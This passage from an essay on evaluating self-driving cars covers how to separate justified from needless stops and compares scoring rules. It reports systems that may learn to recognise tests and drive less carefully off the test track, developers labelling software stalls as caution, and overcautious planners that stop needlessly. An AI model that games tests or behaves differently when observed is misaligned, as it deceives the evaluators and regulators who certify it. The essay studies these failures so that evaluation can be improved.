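An evaluator can remove whatever the car may have stopped for, instead of removing the stop. *What Do They See?* (2026) describes a set of road images in which an editing program erased one object at a time. The researchers filled each gap realistically so that a driving model would respond to the object's absence and not to an odd-looking patch.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) compared six planners' paths with and without a pedestrian in view. The planner needed to avoid the pedestrian in 787 of 4,428 comparisons. Seeing the pedestrian shifted the path and kept the car at least half a metre further away in only 15 of those 787. One planner moved towards the pedestrian more often than away. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) also found that some planners reacted to an added hazard by moving in the wrong direction or not far enough. An evaluator therefore has to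 check whether a change in the path made anyone safer.

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested six driving models by inserting pedestrians and stationary cars into the path of real recorded drives, changing only the pixels of the object and its shadow. All six reacted weakly. The best result came from Alpamayo 1.5, whose plans were still unsafe 62 per cent of the time when a pedestrian stood two seconds ahead. Alpamayo writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. It usually wrote that it should slow or stop for the inserted pedestrian, but then mostly failed to brake enough. Evaluators should be equally wary of a system's stated reason for stopping, unless a test shows that the reason affects what the system does.

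Erasing an object from the scene can show what caused a car to stop, but not whether the stop was justified. A car that brakes for a picture of a pedestrian on the side of a bus will drive on when the evaluator erases the picture, just as it would if the evaluator erased a real pedestrian. Caution that remains after the erasure may still be warranted. If the evaluator erases a figure beside a van and the car still slows, it may be slowing in case somebody else is behind the van.

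The evaluator therefore needs several versions of the scene, for instance one without the figure, one without the van and one with a hand truck in the figure's place. If the car stops for the hand truck just as it does for a person, the evaluator has good evidence that its caution comes from limited ability.

### Checking the car's estimates

Some systems attach a probability to what they detect, such as a 10 per cent chance that a shape is a person. These estimates are calibrated if about 10 per cent of the shapes with that estimate turn out to be people. In general, for every stated probability p,

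$$P(\text{person} \mid \text{stated probability} = p) = p$$

If only one in 1,000 of those shapes is a person, the system overestimates the danger, and a stop that looks right given its estimate may be unwarranted. If half of them are people, the system underestimates the danger.

A calibrated system can still perceive badly. In a hypothetical test, two cars each encounter 1,000 shapes beside the road, of which 100 are people. Each car stops when it estimates that the chance of a shape being a person is above 5 per cent.

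| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 10% for all 1,000 | 50% for 200, 0% for 800 |
| People among those shapes | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 200, 0 of 800 |
| Stops | 1,000 | 200 |
| Stops for objects | 900 | 100 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Both cars are calibrated, and both follow the same sensible rule. Car A makes nine times as many stops for objects because it can't distinguish them from people. The Brier score reflects this difference by averaging the squared gap between the estimate and the truth (1 for a person, 0 for an object), so a lower score is better.

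Engineers can often identify a shape from a closer view as the car passes. It is harder to check the estimated chance that somebody will step out, because the car's stop may change what that person does. Checking estimates of rare dangers also requires huge samples, just as it does for rare collisions. A planner that turns images straight into a path may give no probability to check.

### Asking reviewers for the reason

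Experts can watch a recording and assign the stop a reason code, such as "person might enter the road", "object misidentified" or "sensor fault". In a root-cause analysis, engineers also trace the stop through the software to find which component led to it. Reviewers can consider details that a formula misses, but they don't always agree.

The percentage of cases on which two reviewers agree can be misleading. If each calls 90 per cent of stops justified, they will agree on 82 per cent by chance alone. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

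$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If the two reviewers agree on 88 per cent of stops, kappa is 0.06/0.18, or about 0.33. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined hospital records from 1984, doctors agreed fairly well on whether treatment had injured a patient (kappa 0.61) but much less on whether the injury was due to negligence (kappa 0.24). Judging whether a stop was justified is closer to judging negligence, since both depend on what a competent person would have done. Reviewers of driving may do better or worse, so an evaluator should measure their agreement before relying on their codes.

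Knowing the outcome can also influence reviewers. In a 1991 experiment by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, anaesthetists rated the same care as appropriate about 30 percentage points less often when they read that the patient's injury was permanent rather than temporary. An evaluator can reduce this bias by ending the recording reviewers see when the car begins to brake.

### Two entries for ability-limited caution

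Ability-limited caution is the hardest kind to classify, because the stop was right but also reveals a weakness. Recording it as a failure rewards the developer for making the car less likely to stop, as with Drone L, but recording it as justified gives the developer no reason to improve the cameras.

The evaluator should record two judgments for each encounter: whether the car decided well given the information it had, and whether it could perceive and do as much as a competent driver.

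| Encounter | Decision | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Car stops for the half-hidden figure | Right | Sufficient |
| Car stops dead for somebody loading boxes | Wrong | Sufficient |
| Car stops for a hand truck that it sees as a blur | Right | Insufficient |
| Car drives past the same blur at full speed | Wrong | Insufficient |

An evaluator needs different methods to assess the car's decision and its ability. Calibration and a replay based on the car's own estimates help with the decision. To assess ability, the evaluator can use a reference driver with a human's view, or replace the person with a hand truck. Poor ability can also come from the planner rather than from perception. PDM-Closed can't change lanes, and Distelzweig and colleagues say that this tends to make it overly conservative. A planner that can't go round a parked lorry is right to wait behind it, but a better planner would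 go round.

Work by Theodoridis and colleagues suggests that evaluators can learn something about both how a driving model sees and how it decides, even if a developer objects that modern models don't have separate parts for the two. The researchers retrained only the part of the planner ReCogDrive that produces the path, and left the part that interprets the image unchanged. Showing the model the inserted object improved its safety score by 0.5 percentage points before retraining and by 41.4 points afterwards. The model could apparently recognise a blocked road before retraining, so its weakness was mainly in how it responded.

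The ability entry has to count towards certification. Otherwise a developer could fit a vehicle with poor cameras, program it to stop for every blur and still have a perfect record of decisions.

### Gaming the labels and the tests

A developer who assigns the reason codes has an incentive to label every stall as precaution. Random audits can discourage this if the samples are large enough. Suppose a developer labels 1,000 stops as justified when 50 were software stalls. An auditor who checks 20 at random has about a 36 per cent chance of finding none of the 50. Checking 60 cuts that chance to below 5 per cent. The auditor needs the sensor data as well as the developer's explanation, and should test some of the claimed reasons by changing the scene. If the car still stalls in a simulation without the pedestrian it supposedly stopped for, the label is probably wrong.

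Labels can distort behaviour even if nobody intends to cheat. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned an existing planner on either the filtered labels or the original ones. In test scenes where the human had failed a check, the planner trained on the original labels scored 2.5 to 3.5 points higher for keeping its lane. Developers who train on "justified" labels that include stalls may similarly teach a car to stall.

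A system can also learn to stop when it recognises a test. Theodoridis and colleagues worried that ReCogDrive might learn to brake at any sign of image editing, so they gave it an equal number of edited scenes in which the same objects stood outside its path and it should drive normally. They also tested it on unedited images of a nearly stationary vehicle ahead, changing only what the model was told about its own speed. Retraining raised its safety score on these images from 6.8 to 54.2 per cent, so it hadn't merely learned to spot edited images.

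Evaluators can pair each dangerous scene with a harmless one that has the same props, lighting and road layout. A car that stops in both may have detected the test or may be unable to tell the scenes apart, and either way it should get no credit for caution. Paired scenes won't expose a car that behaves well on any test track but drives less carefully elsewhere. To detect that, evaluators need records from public roads that show whether the car also slows for half-hidden figures when carrying passengers.

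## Scoring rules that credit justified caution

An evaluator who can tell a justified stop from a needless one still has to turn those judgments into a pass or fail. Several scoring rules could work better than counting finished trips, and some don't require anyone to judge individual stops.

The invented driving test gives a simple way to compare scoring rules. Of its 100 encounters, 12 are ambiguous and carry a 5 per cent risk of a collision if the car proceeds. Vehicle A always proceeds, B stops at those 12, and C stops at those 12 and at 48 others where the way is clear. A good rule would pass B and fail A and C.

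### Separate marks for harm and coverage

In a weighted score, a car can make up for harm with progress. An evaluator can prevent this by setting a limit h on the harm rate H and a minimum c for the coverage K, and requiring the car to meet both:

$$H \le h \quad\text{and}\quad K \ge c$$

The IDx-DR trial used this structure, with separate goals for sensitivity and specificity.

The invented test also has two marks, one for coverage and one for harm. Lowering the coverage mark from 90 to 85 lets B pass, but A still passes 54 per cent of the time because it has so few ambiguous encounters. The evaluator can instead measure coverage on an ordinary mix of streets and harm on a separate set of staged ambiguous encounters. If a car must get through 59 of those without a collision, A's chance of passing drops to just under 5 per cent.

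Developers can train software in the same way. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets the goal of maximizing reward while keeping a measure of harm under a fixed limit. In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots and cars first to reduce harm and then to improve performance. In the second stage, their program raises the weight on harm when harm exceeds the limit and lowers it when harm falls below the limit. They write that setting this weight by hand can be "case-sensitive and time-consuming". They report fewer safety violations and better performance than other safety-constrained training methods. These results are encouraging for the use of harm limits in training, but a regulator needs a limit it can also measure.

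The coverage mark keeps its familiar drawback, because a car that has used up its permitted stops has no reason to stop again.

### Error rates at every level of coverage

Instead of choosing one minimum for coverage, an evaluator can look at how errors change as the system declines more cases. Researchers call this a risk-coverage curve. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) gives the usual definition of the risk, which counts only the cases that the system handles:

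$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{errors in the cases handled}}{\text{number of cases handled}}$$

Suppose A, B and C are the same car with different settings for how readily it stops. On a fourth setting, the car stops in half of the ambiguous encounters.

| Setting | Coverage | Collisions per 100 encounters handled |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.60 |
| Stops at six ambiguous encounters | 94% | 0.32 |
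| B | 88% | 0 |
| C | 40% | 0 |

The curve shows that C's extra 48 stops prevent no collisions. It also shows the highest coverage that keeps risk within a limit, a figure that *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses for software that identifies molecules. If the limit were 0.3 collisions per 100 encounters handled, the car could handle 93 per cent of encounters.

Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) found that the usual area gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. It proposes a different area:

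$$(1-u)\,a\,(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

Here a is the share of cases the system gets right if it never declines, and u is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen error as riskier than a randomly chosen success. Lower scores are better. For the car in the table, a is 0.994 and u is about 0.943, so the score is 0.00036. A car that chose its stops at random would have a u of 0.5 and score 0.003, about eight times worse.

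This number is higher for a car that better identifies where the danger is. But it is the same for A, B and C, which share a curve and differ only in their setting. It therefore measures the car's ability but not its decisions, while a certificate has to cover a car with one particular setting. An evaluator also can't draw the curve unless the developer provides a setting to vary, as Aghajanzadeh and colleagues did with their speed-rating planner.

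### Putting a price on declining

An evaluator can choose one point on the curve by assigning points to each outcome. If each completion earns 1 point, each stop earns 0 and each collision loses λ, A averages 99.4 − 0.6λ, while B scores 88 and C scores 40 for any λ.

| Penalty for a collision | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4 | 88 | 40 |
| 9 | 94 | 88 | 40 |
| 19 | 88 | 88 | 40 |
| 99 | 40 | 88 | 40 |

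The size of the penalty alone determines whether A or B ranks first. But with a pass mark, whether a system passes again depends partly on luck. With a penalty of 99 and a pass mark of 80, A passes whenever it hits nobody, which is still 54 per cent of the time.

Some tests of language models already penalise wrong answers more than declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) subtracts wrong answers from right ones, divides by the number of questions and multiplies by 100. Declining scores 0, so answering improves the expected score only if the answer is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists the current version, on which a negative score means more wrong answers than right ones. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts 4 points per error, which raises the threshold for answering to 80 per cent, and also scores the same answers by plain accuracy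 for comparison. It doesn't tell the systems about the penalty, so it measures how readily they decline as sold.

The best evidence that a penalty can change behaviour comes from training. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, researchers trained copies of a small language model on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, varying only the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the model answered nearly everything and got about 15 per cent wrong. With penalties from 1 to 5, wrong answers fell below 2 per cent, and the model declined far more of the hard puzzles than the easy ones. At a penalty of 20, it declined every puzzle, which made it even less useful than C.

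The researchers then scored each copy under penalties it hadn't trained on. The copy trained without a penalty earned 0.84 points per puzzle when errors weren't penalized, but lost 2.36 when each error carried a 20-point penalty. The copy trained with a 10-point penalty still earned 0.56 under the 20-point penalty. A developer who trains for one penalty can therefore do very badly under another, so a regulator should announce its penalty early and keep it stable.

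*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that telling an already trained model the penalty for a wrong answer works much less well, even when researchers also tell it to use its own confidence to decide. Moon's check for such cases is that a model that declines a question at one threshold should never answer it at a higher one. When the prompt didn't offer "I abstain" as a reply, one model broke this rule or a similar one on up to 40 per cent of questions. An evaluator could apply the check to a car with an adjustable caution setting by making the setting stricter and seeing whether the car drives through any scene where it had stopped before.

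Someone still has to set the penalty for errors. Kalai and colleagues thought it impractical to base the penalty on real-world harm, which varies with the problem, the application and the users. A road regulator has a narrower problem because collisions are a known harm, but manufacturers and the city's residents would probably disagree about how many unfinished trips should count as much as one injury.

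### Ranking safety above progress

A regulator can rank its aims instead of setting an exchange rate between them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method used at nuTonomy, a developer of self-driving cars. Each rule has a measure of how badly an outcome violates it, which for harm to people could be the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A rulebook ranks these rules by priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more badly, it violates some higher-ranked rule less badly. The ranking can be partial, which leaves the developer free to decide between rules that aren't ranked against each other.

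With only harm H and coverage K, in that order, vehicle X beats vehicle Y if

$$H_X < H_Y \quad\text{or}\quad (H_X = H_Y \text{ and } K_X > K_Y)$$

If H is the expected number of collisions, B comes first, C second and A last. B and C tie on harm, so progress decides between them. A can't make up for its collisions by finishing more encounters. If H is instead the number of collisions in one test, A comes first whenever it by chance has no more collisions than B or C.

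Strict ranking can also reward extreme caution. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) explains that even an infinitesimal gain on the first aim outranks a large gain on the second. Suppose proceeding through a clear encounter carries a one-in-a-million risk. C then ranks above B because it drives through fewer encounters and so has a slightly lower expected harm, and a parked car ranks above both. The evaluator therefore has to treat very small differences in harm as ties, and the size of that tolerance is a kind of exchange rate between the two aims.

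The tolerance strongly affected results in an experiment by Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, a different paper with the same main title. They trained simulated cars to cross junctions without traffic lights, ranking safety first, then risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort. In the densest traffic, the ranked planner collided in 35 per cent of runs and succeeded in 64 per cent. A planner trained on a weighted sum of the same aims collided in 54 per cent and succeeded in 43 per cent. Doubling the tolerance cut the ranked planner's success rate to 46 per cent, barely above that of the weighted-sum planner. Ranking can therefore improve both safety and progress, but evaluators shouldn't assume that it will.

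The choice of which measures take priority also matters. *RefineDrive* (2026) rewards a planner for progress only if its path passes NAVSIM's checks on collisions, leaving the road and time to collision. A smaller reward for extra room beyond those limits discourages the planner from driving right up to them. But *Sometimes You Gotta Run Before You Can Walk* (2026) found that including time to collision in the safety reward made its planner too conservative. Training a planner for progress first raised its progress score from 81.7 to 88.8 but lowered the safety measures, and the overall NAVSIM score fell from 87.8 to 85.7. A second stage of training then restored safety.

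In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tested how well a rulebook matches people's judgements of driving. They wrote 19 driving rules, which allow more than 10³⁵ possible orders, and sorted them into a few ranked groups. The rulebook matched people's choices between two paths for a car 80.9 per cent of the time, while two statistical models trained on such choices matched them 79.1 and 82.3 per cent of the time. This is a good result for rules written without the data, as a typical annotator agreed with the majority only about 84 per cent of the time. But Chang and colleagues had to leave out the progress rule because of limits in the dataset, so their result doesn't show whether people want progress ranked below safety.

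They also found a case where the usual order of rules produced unwarranted caution. Several pedestrians walked close to the car, and the rulebook ranked a sudden lane change above holding course because it left them more room. Most people preferred the car to hold its course. Tuning the order to each scene raised agreement to about 86 per cent, but a manufacturer allowed to do this could excuse almost anything the car did.

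### Pairing dangerous scenes with harmless ones

An evaluator can also base a score on paired scenes, one dangerous and one similar but harmless. The car earns credit for a pair only if it holds back in the first scene and goes ahead in the second. If it stops in a share d of the dangerous scenes and independently in a share s of the harmless ones, the share of pairs it gets right is

$$d\,(1-s)$$

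This example assumes that the vehicles respond to the dangerous scenes as they do to ambiguous encounters, and to the harmless ones as they do to clear encounters. Vehicle R is a new car that stops at a random 12 per cent of all encounters.

| | Stops in dangerous scenes | Stops in harmless scenes | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vehicle B | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Vehicle C | 100% | 55% | 45% |
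| Vehicle R | 12% | 12% | 11% |

R and B have the same average coverage, so a coverage mark would hardly distinguish them, but R gets only about one pair in nine right.

*GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single accuracy score can hide a model's failure to tell safe instructions from dangerous ones. AI models saw a picture of a room and judged whether a household instruction was safe. Each safe instruction was paired with a dangerous one. Lighting a candle on the coffee table was safe, for instance, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill beside the curtains was not. A model that gave the same answer every time would judge half of the instructions correctly but get no pair fully right. GPT-5.2 judged 56.8 per cent of the instructions correctly but got both instructions right in only 15.7 per cent of the 1,512 pairs, having approved most of the dangerous instructions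 along with the safe ones.

Paired tests can also separate caution from inability. In *HazardArena* (2026), a robot is told to put a power bank on a tray in one scene and on a stovetop in the other, using the same movements. A robot that completes the tray task but refuses the stovetop task has shown some judgment, while one that can't do either gets no credit for leaving the stovetop empty.

*ExceptionDrive* has 3,181 pairs of driving scenes with and without an added hazard, but it scores only the scene with the hazard. It tries to detect overreaction by checking whether the car leaves about the required distance d₀ from the hazard. If the car stays out of the hazard and its actual distance is d, this measure is

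$$\frac{d_0}{|d-d_0|+d_0}$$

If the required distance is 2 metres, a car that leaves 4 metres scores 0.50, while one that passes at 10 centimetres scores 0.51. This example shows why *ExceptionDrive* warns against using this measure alone as a safety score. Scoring the harmless scene would be a better way to detect overreaction.

Badly made test pairs let a system score well without recognizing the danger. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026) examined sets of paired images and requests for AI models. In one set, a model could rank the dangerous cases above the safe ones very well from the text of the request alone. Similarly, if every dangerous driving scene contained a white van, a developer could get full marks with a car that stops for white vans. Evaluators should vary such incidental details and keep some pairs secret.

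### How many pairs would separate B from C?

If B never makes a mistake, very few pairs are enough. C has a 45 per cent chance of getting each pair right, so its chance of getting four in a row right is about 4 per cent.

Real scenes would be harder, and even a good car would sometimes make mistakes. Suppose B gets 90 per cent of pairs right and C still gets 45 per cent. If the pass mark is nine pairs out of 12, B passes about 97 per cent of the time and C about 4 per cent, so roughly a dozen pairs are enough to distinguish them.

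The number rises steeply when the cars are more alike. For two cars with success rates p₁ and p₂, whose average is p, the usual estimate of the number of pairs per car is

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2p(1-p)}+0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Suppose an evaluator accepts a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. *Physical AI* (2026) gives a requirement of about 356 trials for each system to distinguish rates of 60 and 70 per cent. To distinguish B at 90 per cent from a slightly more timid car at 80 per cent, the evaluator would need about 200 pairs for each.

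Testing both cars on the same pairs can reduce the number needed, because the evaluator can then use McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs where one car succeeds and the other fails. Six such pairs, all in B's favour, would be enough for significance at the 5 per cent level. If B made no mistakes, testing about 11 pairs would produce six that C failed.

These figures assume that the pairs are independent tests. Twelve versions of the same street corner would provide much less evidence than 12 different streets. A dozen pairs also provide little evidence about rare situations, such as a child following a ball out from behind an ambulance, unless the pairs include them.

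### An allowance based on human drivers

Instead of fixing the number of stops beforehand, an evaluator can show the same scenes to human drivers and see how often they stop. If a share q of drivers stops in each scene, the expected number of stops and its variance are

$$E=\sum_i q_i \qquad V=\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)$$

Suppose 90 per cent of drivers stop at each ambiguous encounter and 2 per cent at each clear one. E is then about 12.6 and the standard deviation, √V, is about 1.7. Allowing 1.645 standard deviations either way gives a range of 10 to 15 stops. B passes with 12, C fails with 60, and A fails with none. A's failure is the most useful result because the evaluator can detect its lack of caution without waiting for it to hit someone.

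The acceptable range of stops depends on the route. If a test included 20 ambiguous encounters, the upper limit would rise to 22 stops, and B would pass with 20 stops, though it would fail under a fixed minimum of 85 completions.

R would often pass too, because the total doesn't show where the car stopped. The evaluator can fix this by penalizing each stop by the share of drivers who went ahead in the same situation, and each failure to stop by the share who stopped.

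| | Charge for stops | Charge for going ahead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A | 0 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| Vehicle B | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| Vehicle C | 48.2 | 0.8 | 49.0 |
| Vehicle R (average) | 10.5 | 11.1 | 21.5 |

B scores best by a wide margin. An unneeded stop and a failure to make a needed one carry the same penalty, so A scores better than C. An evaluator who disagreed with equal penalties could keep a separate limit for each column.

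NAVSIM's human filter is a crude existing version. It relies on one driver per scene, who may have been the one in ten who didn't stop. The filter's details also affect the results. *DriveFuture* (2026) uses different names for scores from the older and corrected filters, because the older one could still penalise a planner for something the human also did.

An allowance needs many drivers, because with 20 per scene, a true stopping rate of 90 per cent could easily be measured as 80 or 100. Drivers also differ in temperament, so a fair range for the total would be wider than the formula suggests. The choice of drivers matters even more, because if they are in a hurry, the allowance will favour A. Even careful drivers can't set a fair rate for a car whose sensors detect a child the drivers can't see.

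### "No result" as a third verdict

An evaluator could return "no result" after only 12 ambiguous encounters and keep testing, instead of passing or failing the car. For example, the evaluator could fail a car at its first collision and pass it on the harm test after 59 ambiguous encounters without one. Car A would then pass about 5 per cent of the time, and the test would reach a verdict on it after only about 19 ambiguous encounters on average.

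B would also have no result after the first 100 encounters. It would need almost 500 encounters in ordinary traffic to meet 59 ambiguous ones, so its maker would pay for a much longer test to prove what was already true. C would also pass the harm test, but the evaluator could fail it on coverage long before then.

Robotics researchers use tests of this kind to compare control software. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), the evaluator sets the acceptable error rate and a maximum number of trials, then decides after each trial whether to stop or run another. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) found that such tests needed 25 to 35 per cent fewer trials than fixed-size tests. Giving partial credit for unfinished tasks could reduce the number further. For a car, that might mean recording how close it came to a pedestrian as well as whether it hit them.

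When testing continues after "no result", every trial should stay on the record, and the evaluator should decide beforehand what happens if a manufacturer reaches the maximum number of trials. If manufacturers could discard their records and start again, A could repeat the original 12 ambiguous encounters until it got through them, and it would succeed within three attempts about 90 per cent of the time. The maximum also shouldn't be too low, since *Physical AI* calculates that after 20 successes in 20 trials, the true success rate could still be as low as 83 per cent.

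For rare dangers, the outcome might remain "no result" for years. A manufacturer would then press for provisional approval, and the regulator would have to decide whether the public should take part in the remaining trials.

### The case for one simple threshold

A regulator might still reasonably prefer a single published limit. Manufacturers can test against it before they apply, and small companies can do so without hiring statisticians. Inspectors in different countries are likely to reach the same verdict. A regulator that refuses approval can point to the limit, and the company can't argue that its stops were justified or that the reference drivers were too bold.

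More elaborate rules give companies much more to argue about. Chang and colleagues had a rule about staying on the correct side of the road, and applying it to the centre of the car instead of the whole car changed how the rulebook ranked 69 pairs of paths. Lawyers would soon find such details to dispute. NHTSA faces a court challenge even to a standard that depends mostly on whether a car touched a dummy.

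Changing one number in the invented test was enough to separate B from C, so a simple threshold can achieve a lot. Much of the unfairness to cautious machines comes from thresholds that nobody checked against what a competent driver would do.

But a clear number can still be wrong, as the minimum of 90 was. A limit on unfinished trips alone also can't catch A, so the test needs at least a second limit, on harm. It is probably most practical to do the complicated work before the test, for instance by using reference drivers to choose the coverage mark, and then publish two plain limits. A dozen or more secret pairs would also check where the car stops, and a threshold of "nine out of 12" is about as easy to enforce as any other.

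| Design | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One limit on unfinished trips | C, if the limit is sensible | A; fails B if the limit is too strict |
| Separate marks for harm and coverage | C, and A if there are enough ambiguous encounters | Stops in the wrong places; the incentive once a car has used up its stops |
| Risk-coverage curve | Stops that prevent no harm; poor ability to recognise danger | Which setting the car should use, if reduced to an area |
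| Priced declining | A on average, if the penalty is high enough; C | A in a short test with a pass mark; a badly chosen price |
| Ranked rules | Harm offset by progress | Excessive caution, if there is no tolerance for tiny differences |
| Paired scenes | A, C and random stopping | Situations nobody staged; cars that recognise the props |
| Allowance from reference drivers | C, and A before it hits anyone | Dangers the drivers couldn't see; random stopping, if only the total counts |
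| "No result" and further trials | Passes that depend on luck | Very rare dangers; repeated attempts, if the record can restart |
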